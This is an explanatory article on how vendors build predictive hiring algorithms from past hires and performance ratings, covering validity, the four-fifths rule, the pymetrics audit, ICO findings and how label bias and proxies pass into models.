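# Predictive hiring algorithms trained on past hires and performance ratings: how vendors build them and what they can inherit

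## What is a predictive hiring algorithm?

A predictive hiring algorithm is a statistical model that scores new job applicants using records of people an employer has already judged, either as applicants or as employees. Usually a vendor builds the tool and sells it to an employer, the client, which uses the scores to decide which applications to review more closely.

Employers tested applicants long before predictive models existed. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) traces the practice from the Chinese civil service examinations to the mental tests of the early 1900s and the US government's testing of soldiers in the two World Wars, after which industry adopted it widely. Cognitive tests have disadvantaged minority applicants for as long as the tests have been in general use, often in jobs where minority employees perform about as well as their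 white colleagues. Predictive models may do the same, and because they learn from an employer's past judgements, they may also repeat the flaws in those judgements. Advocates hope that a model that applies the same weights to everyone will treat applicants more fairly than a hurried recruiter does.

### Where in hiring the models work

Raghavan and colleagues divide hiring into four stages, with loose boundaries between them. The stages are sourcing, which builds a pool of candidates; screening, which narrows the pool to the people the employer will interview; interviewing; and selection, when the employer decides who gets an offer. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) treat interviews as part of selection and add a last stage, evaluation, for what happens to people after they start work. They include evaluation because managers' records of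 ratings, promotions and departures become the data for the next round of screening models.

Employers can buy software for every stage of hiring. Some tools write and place job advertisements, and others estimate how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary. The predictive models covered here are used mostly for screening, and they use more than résumés. Fabris and colleagues describe questionnaires and puzzle games that measure how a candidate plays, sometimes to find people who play like current employees. They also describe recorded video interviews in which a model analyzes facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice.

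Employers want predictive hiring algorithms because recruiters have many applications to screen and little time for each. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a Fortune 500 company recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science. It received about 200 applications per opening, and its recruiters rejected 95% of them on the application alone. They interviewed the remaining ten or so applicants, and nine in ten interviews ended without a hire. In another study, of software engineering jobs, recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. A model can rank all 200 applications at once, so that recruiters spend their time on those at the top of the list. Li and colleagues note that algorithms rarely make the final hiring decision, but the 190 or so applicants rejected at screening never reach that stage.

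### How a model learns to score people

Nearly all of these tools rely on supervised learning. The vendor fits a model to past examples with known outcomes, then uses it to predict the outcomes of new cases. For example, suppose a call centre wants to predict how supervisors will rate new staff, and has records on eight people who do the job now.

| Employee | Earlier call-centre job | Passed a puzzle game | Supervisor's rating (1 to 5) |
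|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 5 |
| B | yes | yes | 4 |
| C | yes | no | 4 |
| D | yes | no | 3 |
| E | no | yes | 3 |
| F | no | yes | 3 |
| G | no | no | 2 |
| H | no | no | 2 |

Each row is an incumbent, meaning a person who already holds the job. The two middle columns are features, the pieces of information the model may use. The supervisor's rating is the target, the outcome to predict, and the number in the last column is each person's label. To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the labels, usually by making the sum of the squared gaps as small as it can. For these eight people the best weights are:

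score = 2.0 + 1.5 × (earlier job) + 1.0 × (passed the game)

where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. An employee with both features scores 4.5, halfway between A's rating and B's.

Now two people apply. One has worked in a call centre but failed the game, and scores 3.5. The other passed the game but has no experience, and scores 3.0. Neither has worked for the client, so both scores are predictions based on the records of eight other people. If the client sets the cut-off at 3.5, a recruiter reads only the first application. If the cut-off is 3.0, the recruiter reads both. The client can instead have recruiters work down a ranked list, which has much the same effect when they run out of time before reaching the lower-ranked applicants.

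This arithmetic doesn't check whether the supervisor rated people fairly. Training uses the labels as if they were true, and the predictions rest on the assumption that what held for past employees will hold for future applicants.

Real models differ mainly in scale and choice of target. Li and colleagues used 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Their features covered degrees, fields of study, the standing of the applicant's college, internships, earlier employers and referrals, along with race and gender in the main version. They used a logit LASSO, a form of regression that produces a probability and drops features that add little. The model predicted whether the firm would hire an applicant if it interviewed them, so its labels recorded the firm's own decisions rather than job performance.

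### What sets these models apart from other screening software

Most sizeable employers keep applications in an applicant tracking system, a database that often lets recruiters filter out résumés that do not meet the listed requirements. A recruiter who searches for "Python" is using a keyword filter, and an online form that rejects anyone without a driver's licence is applying a fixed rule. In both cases a person chose the criterion without consulting data on how past employees performed. Such rules can still exclude one group more than another, but anyone who knows the rule can understand and challenge it. That is much harder with weights that a computer has fitted to dozens or hundreds of features.

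This distinction excludes many vendors. When Raghavan and colleagues surveyed the market in 2019, they set aside 22 of the 45 companies they found at the screening stage because they either did not obviously predict anything (some only checked whether a candidate's code ran correctly) or did not offer an explicit assessment.

A general language model prompted to read résumés was trained on a vast body of text. Unless someone trains it further on labels from the client, it cannot pick up that client's past decisions as the call-centre model does, though it may have biases of its own. Buyers may find it hard to tell which kind of tool they have. Workday, which sells a widely used applicant tracking system, bought the prediction company HiredScore to build more AI into its platform, so a recruiter may see filters and predictions on the same screen.

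### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a score carries true information about how a person will do the job. In the United States the term also has legal weight. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and it established the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to enforce the ban. In 1978 the EEOC issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures, which set standards for how employers choose staff. Raghavan and colleagues list the three forms of evidence for validity that the EEOC accepts under them:

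- Criterion validity means that scores correlate with a meaningful job outcome, such as sales. The call centre could score its next fifty hires, put the scores in a drawer for a year, and then see whether the high scorers earned better ratings.
- Content validity means that the test puts candidates in situations like those of the job. A coding interview does this for a programmer, and a mock customer call would do it for the call centre.
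- Construct validity means that the test measures an underlying characteristic, such as grit or leadership, that good performance requires.

Vendors of supervised models naturally rely on criterion-related validation, since they build the model to match an outcome. The weak point is the outcome, because a model might predict supervisors' ratings very well even if those ratings are a poor guide to who does good work. Testing a model on the people whose records were used to build it also proves little. The formula above fits its eight employees closely but might do badly on a ninth. Many psychologists reject the Guidelines' idea of validity, though they broadly agree that a test needs some form of validation.

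### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US law gives an applicant two ways to challenge a screening tool. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as the call centre would if it took half a point off every woman's score. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a group from a practice that is neutral on its face, and a plaintiff need not show that anyone intended it. On the most common reading of Title VII, as Raghavan and colleagues set it out in 2019, a disparate impact case has three steps:

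1. The plaintiff shows a significant disparity in selection rates between groups.
2. The employer defends the procedure by showing that it is valid and that the business needs it.
3. The plaintiff can still win by producing an alternative with less adverse impact that the employer could have used at little cost.

For the first step, the Guidelines provide a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. A ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. Suppose the tool advances 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 42 of 100 in another. The second group's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, so it falls below 0.8. The tool would have had to advance 48 of that group's applicants for the ratio to reach 0.8.

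The rule is crude, which matters when a vendor advertises that its product meets it. The ratio depends on the cut-off. If the client in this example lowered the cut-off and passed 90 of the first group and 72 of the second, the gap would still be 18 people in every hundred, but the ratio would be exactly 0.80. The ratio also doesn't reflect how many people applied. With 100 applicants in each group, two groups with equal chances would differ by 18 or more passes only about 1% of the time. With ten in each group, 6 passes against 4 gives a worse ratio, 0.67, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Scholars disagree about whether and how to add statistical tests to the rule.

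A tool with a low ratio may still be lawful, since the employer still has its defence, and its scores may still be right. The American Psychological Association's principles for personnel selection focus on predictive bias, where a test systematically over- or under-predicts for one group, and explicitly reject the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes. A tool whose predictions were equally accurate for both groups could meet these principles and still have a ratio of 0.70.

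### How many employers use them

Nobody seems to have counted how many employers use this kind of model. Published figures range from under a fifth to nearly all, mostly because the surveys asked different people about different things.

The broadest measure comes from a US Census Bureau survey that covers employers of every size outside farming. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Human resources was one of the 15 functions on the questionnaire, according to Grundy and Breaux (2026) in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, so by this measure, at most 18% of firms used AI in hiring. Bonney and colleagues report that only about 10% of the businesses responded, some 117,000. The survey may also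 miss firms that run a scoring model inside their applicant tracking system without thinking of it as AI.

SHRM, the US association for human resources professionals, reported higher numbers in *The State of AI in HR 2026*. In December 2025, 39% of the HR professionals it surveyed had AI in their HR function, and 27% had it in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had AI in HR. SHRM drew its sample from its own research panel and did not weight it, and businesses that have an HR professional are larger than most. The figures also include many routine uses other than prediction, such as parsing résumés and scheduling interviews. Elsewhere, SHRM lists writing job postings among the most common uses, along with screening and matching résumés.

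Companies that sell résumé services report the highest recent figures. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that nearly 80% of 1,000 hiring managers polled by Resume Genius in March 2026 said they used AI somewhere in recruitment. A later Resume Genius poll of 1,500 put the share at 87%, with 58% using AI to screen résumés. The results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In the March poll, 19% said that AI screened out some candidates by rules that people had set, which describes a filter, and only 6% said that it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that two months later, 65% of hiring managers polled by another résumé company, MyPerfectResume, said that AI rejected applicants before a person looked at them. That difference is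 too large to be explained by two months of change in hiring practice. Both companies also sell help with getting past automated screening, so their headline figures call for some caution.

Older surveys came closer to measuring the use of predictive tools. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 39% of HR executives reported using predictive analytics in hiring, up from 10% in 2016, and 41% of US firms used algorithms to predict how well a worker would fit. Even these figures did not distinguish models trained on a client's own staff from models a vendor had built in advance for many clients. The often-quoted figure of 94% comes from a 2021 survey of employers in the US, the UK and Germany by Fuller and colleagues, and it covers any automated tool that filters or ranks candidates, including keyword filters.

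Some employers use a predictive model without having bought one. Li and colleagues point out that LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter use machine learning to decide which applicants to recommend for an opening. A small business that posts a vacancy there may therefore be reading a list that a model has already sorted.

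## How do vendors build one?

Vendors keep their models and the employee data behind them private. Outsiders know about these models mainly from the vendors' own websites, one company that opened its code and records to researchers, and inspections by the UK's data protection regulator.

### The 2019 survey of 18 vendors

Raghavan and colleagues took the 300 best-funded companies in the recruiting category of Crunchbase, a database of start-ups and their funding. They added 22 more from reports by Upturn, a civil rights group that studies technology, and RedThread Research, an HR research firm. They dropped 39 companies that had no website in English. Most of the others, such as job boards, did not assess candidates at the screening stage, and removing those left 45. The researchers then removed 22 that offered no obvious prediction or no explicit assessment and five that published too little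 to judge, which left 18 vendors.

In April 2019 the researchers read each vendor's whole website, following every internal link, downloading the white papers and watching the webinars. They looked for the kind of assessment sold, the outcome it predicted, whose data had gone into it, the evidence of its validity and any claims about bias. They did not ask for sales demonstrations, and they left out news articles and conference videos so that they could compare all 18 vendors on the same kind of evidence.

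Fourteen of the 18 vendors had 50 or fewer employees. Eleven sold questionnaires, six analyzed video interviews and six used games, with some overlap. Fifteen adapted their assessments to the client, eight by building models from data on the client's past and current employees and seven without such data. It was unclear from the other three vendors' websites which approach they took. Vendors generally let the client decide what to predict, and common choices were performance reviews, sales figures and length of stay.

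Vendors published little evidence of validity. Raghavan and colleagues recorded no information about validation for 13 of the 18 vendors. Good&Co provided the best evidence, with several fairly rigorous studies of its personality test, but it published nothing comparable for the algorithm that recommended candidates by "culture fit". More vendors, 15 of the 18, mentioned bias on their websites, mostly in general terms.

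A survey of websites cannot show whether any particular model is accurate or discriminates, and a vendor may do more or less than its marketing describes. The survey also counts every vendor once, whatever its size. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that HireVue, one of the 18, had over 60% of the Fortune 100 as clients by May 2023. Its methods therefore reach far more applicants than those of a start-up with a handful of customers. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues had similar trouble with the evidence when they studied some of the same vendors in 2020. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, says they found a gap between what vendors claimed about tackling discrimination and what they offered to support those claims.

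### A custom build, step by step

A custom assessment is a model a vendor builds for one client from that client's employee data. Suppose the call centre from the earlier example now has 300 agents and orders one. Raghavan and colleagues work through a similar hypothetical case, and many of the difficulties below come from their account.

The vendor and the client must first agree on what the job is. "Call-centre agent" might cover sales, complaints and technical support. A broad definition gives the vendor data on more people, but it also mixes teams that may differ in more than their work. If the technical team is mostly men and gets the best ratings, a single model may give higher scores for whatever distinguishes that team from the others, including traits unrelated to answering calls well.

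The next step is to choose the target, the outcome the model will predict. In principle the client decides what it values and the vendor finds a way to measure it, but many companies lack complete or accessible performance records, so the vendor uses the data available. The call centre has supervisors' ratings and leaving dates. Ratings may reflect a supervisor's prejudices, and leaving dates may reflect who had the longest commute or the worst shifts. Fabris and colleagues report that vendors and employers often use turnover data to improve hiring systems.

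The client's files contain ratings but no game or questionnaire results, so current staff have to take the assessment. Some will refuse and others won't have time. Suppose 120 of the 180 day-shift agents complete it, but only 20 of the 120 night-shift agents do. Night staff are 40% of the workforce but 14% of the data. If most of them are recent immigrants, the model will be trained on very few examples of good agents from that group. It will have no examples of people the call centre turned down, since nobody knows how they would have performed.

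The vendor then matches each person's answers or gameplay to their rating and fits the model. A traditional test designer would start from research linking some trait to good work. A vendor with thousands of data points per person can instead search for anything that correlates with the target, such as the rhythm of a candidate's voice or their reaction time. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a correlation nobody can explain may not hold for the next group of applicants, and that it is hard for an expert to notice when a feature is standing in for age, sex or disability. Under the professional principles of industrial psychologists, test designers should establish a clear rationale for the link between scores and the job. In 2019, some vendors had even less insight into their features because they bought facial analysis software from other companies and could not audit it thoroughly.

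The vendor then tests how well the model predicts for people it did not learn from, and whether it passes some groups more often than others. Both results depend on who is in the test. Raghavan and colleagues give the example of recent college graduates applying for sales jobs in Michigan and high-school dropouts applying to stock warehouses in New York. A model could show no gap between groups in one population and a large gap in the other. If the call centre's vendor tests on graduates, it learns little about the people who will apply.

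The client also needs a cut-off. The impact ratio depends on where the cut-off falls, so a vendor's test at one level doesn't show what the ratio will be if the client later sets a stricter one because it has received many applications.

Once the model is running, recruiters decide how much to rely on it. *Recruitment rewired*, a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The evidence came from more than 30 employers who volunteered to talk to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. The report also says that employers who do involve people should do so for every candidate at a given stage. If a recruiter rereads a rejected application only when the applicant's school looks familiar, only applicants from those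 schools get a second chance.

Finally, the vendor updates the model, often with records of people the model helped select. Fabris and colleagues call this a feedback loop. If the first version wrongly rejected most night-shift workers, the second version will have even fewer of their records to learn from.

### How pymetrics trained its models

Pymetrics, a company founded to screen applicants with games, is the vendor that outsiders know best. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, inspected its source code in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, though the auditors kept control of the methods and results. They checked whether the software enforced the four-fifths rule as pymetrics said it did, but not whether the games measure anything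 relevant to work. Bommasani and colleagues later obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto their research.

To build an algorithm, a job analyst from pymetrics first asked the client about the role and how the client judged performance in it. The client then identified its high performers in that job, and they played pymetrics' games. The core set had 12 games adapted from psychological studies, and some applicants later played 16. The games were meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust and planning ability. Players could not win or lose, because only how they played counted.

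pymetrics assembled three sets of players:

- The "in group" was the client's high performers, at least 50 people and typically no more than 100. They were the positive examples.
- The "out group" came from the pymetrics database, which held more than two million players by 2020. They were the negative examples. Bommasani and colleagues describe them as random profiles, and Wilson and colleagues add that pymetrics sampled them to approximate the likely applicants.
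- The "bias group" usually held more than 10,000 players who had volunteered their sex and race. pymetrics used it to compare pass rates between groups and kept it out of the training.

The code that Wilson and colleagues read reduced each player's results to 64 features. Before training, pymetrics dropped players who had missed more than two games, pulled extreme values back into a set range and filled in missing values with the median for that feature. The auditors examined the use of medians closely because some racial groups had more missing data than others, and a median drawn from everyone may suit one group better than another. Other ways of filling in missing values barely changed the model's impact ratios. The auditors also found that men and women differed significantly on 19 of the 64 features by one statistical test and on 30 by another, although no game asked about sex. With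 thousands of players in the comparison, even slight differences can be statistically significant, so these counts don't measure how large the differences were.

The model was a support vector machine, which treats each player as a point in a 64-dimensional space, with one dimension per feature, and finds the boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin. A new applicant's score depends on which side of the boundary they fall on and how far they are from it. Wilson and colleagues considered this a reasonable choice for a small set of labelled examples, but 50 people are few for 64 features. Even if no feature were related to high performance, about three of the 64 would still appear to separate the groups at the usual 5% significance level.

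pymetrics then searched for the combination of features that predicted best with the smallest gaps between groups, a method that belongs with other vendors' attempts to remove bias. If no model met its standards for both accuracy and fairness, the analyst could go back to the client and choose the high performers again. Nothing in the software prevented a data scientist from putting an untested model into use. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors judged a reasonable safeguard. It also told the auditors that it retested models on real applicants after launch and replaced any that failed, but they did not examine that process.

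Clients could set their own cut-offs. In 2020 pymetrics typically sorted applicants into three tiers, with boundaries at the 50th and 70th percentiles. Bommasani and colleagues used a single cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, as pymetrics recommended to them. At that cut-off, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treat this as rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, more than recruiters could have read.

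An applicant could play only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results if they applied for another job through it within that time. Someone who played badly because they were distracted one afternoon would be judged on those results for most of a year. Different clients' models could weigh the results differently, but a custom model was not always exclusive to one client. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one employer.

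### What the score means

Bommasani and colleagues write that clients influenced a pymetrics model mainly by choosing the high performers. That choice largely determines what the score means. The call-centre model in the earlier example compared well-rated agents with poorly rated ones. The pymetrics model compared a client's best employees with other people who had played the games, most of whom had never done the job. Its score therefore measured how closely an applicant resembled the employees the client had chosen, rather than predicting how well the applicant would work.

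A small example shows the difference. Suppose that 80% of a bank's best analysts play a gambling game cautiously, and so do 80% of its worst. In the vendor's database only 40% of players are cautious. Among this bank's analysts, caution has no connection with performance, and a model that compared the best with the worst would ignore it. A model that compares the best analysts with the database, giving both sets equal weight, scores the two kinds of player like this:

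- cautious player: 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67
- incautious player: 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25

With a cut-off of 0.5, every cautious applicant passes and every other applicant fails.

The bank might argue that caution does matter, because reckless analysts do so badly that it never hires them or soon fires them. But the numbers would look the same if the bank had recruited for years from two or three universities whose students happen to play cautiously. If caution is less common among women or older applicants, for example, the model will pass fewer of them for a reason that may be unrelated to the work. The bias group was meant to catch such gaps for sex and race, but pymetrics had no equivalent test for age or disability in the seven categories that Wilson and colleagues checked.

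Some vendors openly sold tools for finding candidates who resemble current employees. Good&Co invited employers to "[r]eplicate your top performers", and both it and Teamscope offered tools for matching a candidate to a particular team. Raghavan and colleagues doubt that anyone could audit team-matching tools properly, since each team would have its own model and few applicants to test it on. They are more sympathetic to vendors about the broader problem that no company has an objective measure of a good employee. Vendors can fairly reply that human recruiters also rely on subjective evaluations, skewed samples and a sense of who will fit in.

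### Semi-custom and pre-built assessments

To build a custom assessment, a vendor needs a client with enough employees in the job. Alternatively, the vendor can train the model on other people, with or without some tailoring to the client.

| Type | Whose data go into it | How the vendor tailors it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | The client's own employees | The client picks the target and the employees | Few people to learn from |
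| Semi-custom | People outside the client | Experts pick the traits that matter for the job | The choice of traits is a judgement |
| Pre-built | People outside the client, often at many employers | Not at all, or only by type of job | The client's job or applicants may be different |

In a semi-custom assessment, the vendor already has a way to score a fixed list of traits. Koru, for instance, measured seven, including "grit" and "presence". Experts read the client's job description, decide which traits matter most and combine them into one score. Another vendor, 8 and Above, profiled more than 60 traits from a 30-second video and reported a single number tailored to the client. This method doesn't use the client's performance ratings, so the model cannot copy the prejudices in them. But the experts may favour traits that fit the people who already do the job, and an expert who decides that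 a sales role needs "presence" has no record of outcomes to check the decision against.

Vendors design pre-built assessments for a type of job, such as sales, or as a general report on traits like leadership and teamwork. Using data from many employers gives the vendor a more varied idea of what a good employee looks like, and one client's odd records have less effect on the model. Deciding what counts as a correct score is difficult because nobody can observe a trait like grit directly. The vendor has to check its model against an existing psychological test, and different tests of the same trait don't agree perfectly. Any bias in the older test can also pass into the new one.

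The choice between these types is between a few records that fit the client and many that may not. Suppose a puzzle score has a correlation of 0.2 with supervisors' ratings among 50 employees of one client. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.08 and 0.45, so the puzzle might be useless or quite valuable. If the vendor found the same correlation among 5,000 employees at a hundred companies, the plausible range would shrink to between 0.17 and 0.23. But that estimate would describe the hundred companies together, and the client's job might be unlike most of theirs.

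Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off, where "bias" means systematic error rather than discrimination. The trade-off still matters for discrimination, because a client with 50 employees in a role may have only three from a given minority, too few to tell whether the assessment works for them. Pooled data would include many more, but those employees might work in different conditions or under different managers. Raghavan and colleagues find no clear best practice. They expect large clients to be better able to order custom models, and small ones to buy pre-built assessments and hope the match is close enough.

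### What regulators have found since 2019

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2019 survey. The closest equivalent is the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), which reports on audits of companies that build or supply such tools. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the regulator's staff read design documents and interviewed technical employees, so they saw much that companies don't publish on their websites. The companies took part voluntarily, and the report does not name them. It covers tools for finding candidates as well as screening them, but not generative AI or emotion detection.

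Most of these companies had trained a single model on information from all their clients and supplied it unchanged to each one. Only some gave each client its own model. In 2019, by contrast, 15 of 18 vendors advertised some form of tailoring. This doesn't necessarily mean that custom models have declined, because the ICO looked at a different mix of products, and a vendor can train one central model and still adjust the final score for each client.

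Almost all the companies trained and tested their tools on candidate data they had already collected through their clients. A person who applies to one employer may therefore help shape a shared model that screens applicants at another, usually without knowing it. Many companies could not show that this use was compatible with the reason they had collected the data. Some also described themselves as data processors, which act on a client's instructions, when training a central model made them controllers, which have much heavier legal duties.

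The vendors' testing varied widely. Most knew that unbalanced data could produce biased models, but not all had taken steps to make their samples representative. Some removed demographic details and obvious proxies instead, and others accepted the risk. Several estimated candidates' sex and ethnicity from their names to check for bias, which the ICO considered too unreliable for the purpose. One company had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test because it believed the results were at least better than random. The ICO was fairly lenient because the tool gave only rough grades and recruiters could correct them, but it said "better than random" would usually be too low a standard for a tool that made decisions by itself.

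The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. Clients had often done less checking. The ICO's *Key findings* from its later talks with employers reports that many had not fully assessed whether their recruitment tools were fair, and only a few had made sure the developer had tested for fairness. The ICO saw no employer using emotion detection in video interviews, which suggests that facial analysis has become less common than in 2019, at least among these volunteers.

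The ICO, which enforces data protection law, published no figures from these inspections on how well any tool predicted performance or how often it passed candidates from each group. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that regulators' audits can expose failures in practice but may leave out the provider's name and details of the model. The review treats companies' own publications as evidence of how a product is designed, but not of whether it works.

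The ICO's report is more specific than the 2019 websites about what the models predict. One company the ICO audited predicted whether a recruiter would move a candidate on to the next stage. At another, recruiters corrected the tool's grades, and the tool learned from the corrections. Models like these can be trained without performance ratings, because the labels are recruiters' choices. Zhao and Wei caution that such records mix together whether a recruiter saw the candidate, whether the recruiter liked them, and whether they were qualified. An applicant whose file nobody opened may end up with the same label as one whom a recruiter rejected after reading their file carefully.

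## What does a model learn from past hiring decisions?

An employer with no usable performance data usually still has records of whom it shortlisted, interviewed and hired. A vendor can use those decisions as labels, as one company in the ICO's audits did. The decisions cover rejected applicants as well as successful ones, so the vendor has far more examples than current employees alone could provide. But the model learns what recruiters did, including anything they did unfairly.

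### Being hired and being suitable

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer over several years, and 400 of each could do the job well. Its recruiters hire 50% of the suitable men, 30% of the suitable women and nobody else.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
| Hired | 200 (20%) | 120 (12%) |

A model fitted to these records estimates the chance that recruiters hired someone with a given set of features. Since they hired nobody unsuitable, that chance is a product:

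P(hired | features) = P(suitable | features) × P(hired | suitable, features)

The employer wants to know P(suitable | features), but the hiring records contain only the product of that probability and the rate at which recruiters hired suitable people. If 40% of both men and women are suitable, and recruiters hired 50% of the suitable men but 30% of the suitable women, a model whose only useful information is an applicant's sex scores every man 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and every woman 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Women's scores are 0.6 times men's, although the two groups are equally suitable.

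This is label bias, a systematic gap between the recorded label and what it stands for that is larger for one group than for another. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) defines it by the probability of each recorded label given the true label and the person's group. Here a suitable man has a 0.5 chance of a "hired" label and a suitable woman 0.3. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models label bias as a process that records some suitable members of one group as negatives, and gives the example of a résumé scorer trained on a biased manager's scores. The recruiters here would have hired 200 women at the men's rate, so they turned 80 of those 200, or 40%, into rejections.

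Ranking applicants by score can make the gap much worse. Suppose the applications also include a work test that identifies suitable people perfectly. The model then scores suitable men 0.50, suitable women 0.30 and everyone else zero. The recruiters filled 320 places and gave 120 of them to women. If the employer fills the same number by working down the ranked list, all 320 go to men.

Testing the model on records held back from training would not expose the problem. The model predicts that recruiters hired 12% of women, and the held-back records show the same rate. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that a model can appear to satisfy a fairness measure because the measure has inherited the bias in the labels. Comparing selection rates for men and women requires no labels, so it would reveal the gap, but not its cause. The hiring totals would be the same if 400 men and only 240 women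 had been suitable and the recruiters had hired half of each. To tell the two cases apart, the employer needs other evidence of suitability, such as work samples graded by someone who didn't know who wrote them.

The error also doesn't correct itself with time. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) points out that a firm that rejects a qualified person never sees whether the label was wrong. All of this concerns models that predict the hiring decision itself. A model trained on how hires later performed behaves differently, and *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that it can even favour the group that recruiters held to a higher standard.

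### Why deleting sex and race is not enough

Vendors typically remove sex and race from the data, since a model that used either directly would invite a claim of disparate treatment, according to Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, a policy brief by two of the researchers behind the 2019 survey.

Deleting applicants' sex from the data sometimes works. If nothing else in the example's applications is related to sex, the model can only give all 800 suitable applicants the same score. The recruiters hired 320 of them, so that score is 0.40. The labels are as biased as before, but the model can't score suitable women lower than suitable men.

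Real applications usually contain proxies, features that carry information about a protected trait without naming it. Attendance at a historically Black college is a proxy for race, and a first name is a proxy for sex. Suppose 60% of the women and 10% of the men mention dance on their résumés. Dancing has nothing to do with the job, and the recruiters ignored it.

| Suitable applicants | Women | Men | Hired | Model's score |
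|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention dance | 240 | 40 | 92 of 280 | 0.33 |
| Don't mention dance | 160 | 360 | 228 of 520 | 0.44 |

The model scores dancers 11 points lower because most of them are women, and recruiters hired fewer women. With a cut-off of 0.40, it passes 360 men and 160 women, which is 36% of the men who applied and 16% of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.44. The recruiters' own ratio was 0.6, so the model produces a wider gap than they did, even though it isn't given applicants' sex. It also rejects 40 suitable men who dance. A cut-off of 0.30 would pass all 800 suitable applicants and remove the gap, but that is of little use to an employer with only 320 places.

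For any suitable applicant in this example, the score works out as:

score = 0.30 + 0.20 × P(man | features)

Any feature that changes the probability that the applicant is a man therefore changes the score. Several features together can change that probability a lot, even if each changes it only slightly. For example, in a pool with equal numbers of men and women, there might be five résumé terms that each appear on 60% of women's résumés and 40% of men's, independently of the others. One term alone is weak evidence, giving a 60% probability that the applicant is a woman, but all five together raise it to 88%. A vendor who inspected the terms one by one might reasonably approve them all.

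*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Islev, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) derives a more general version of this formula. The paper measures a model's bias as the average difference in score when the same application is presented as a man's and as a woman's. If the error in the labels depends only on the applicant's group, the model inherits a bias equal to the gap between the groups' average errors multiplied by how much switching the applicant's gender changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man.

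They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as accurate, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by up to 2.5 points on average and trained a model on the altered scores. The model had no gender field, but it had the text of the résumés, essays, transcripts and letters. Switching names, pronouns and similar cues moved the estimated probability by 91 percentage points, so the model inherited about nine tenths of the gap in the labels. At the largest change in scores, which put men and women five points apart, the top fifth of the model's ranking included effectively no women. Few real recruiters can be that biased, but the share of women also fell steeply with smaller changes.

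Islev and colleagues then removed the gender cues from the text, but a model could still predict applicants' gender with an AUC of 81%. This means that, given a randomly chosen woman and a randomly chosen man, the model would rate the woman as more likely to be female 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, found much the same in hiring. They started with 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms. Because men and women often apply for different kinds of work, the researchers paired each man with a woman who had a similar degree, field, skills and length of experience, which left 348,000 résumés. They then removed more and more information from these résumés and measured how well a model could still predict gender.

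| What they removed | Type of model | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 85% |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 78% |
| Also words such as "waitress" | Word counts | 75% |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 75% |
| The same as the row above | Language model | 82% |
| Also the 10,000 most telling terms | Language model | 72% |
| Also the 40,000 most telling terms | Language model | 54% |

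Removing hobbies made almost no difference, although hobbies are the usual example of a proxy. Most of the clues were in ordinary language. "Volunteered", "organized" and "collaboratively" pointed to women, while "founded", "competed" and "technically" pointed to men. The last two rows probably make deletion look more effective than it is, because the researchers didn't retrain the language model after removing the terms, and a retrained model might have relied on other clues.

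They also trained a screening model to predict callbacks, meaning whether a firm had contacted the applicant. It predicted callbacks as well as before until they removed enough terms to lower the AUC for gender to about 70%, and then its predictions started to get worse. Part of that decline may come from losing useful information about skills. But if the firms' recruiters favoured one sex, a model that no longer reproduced that preference would also predict callbacks less well, and this test can't separate the two causes.

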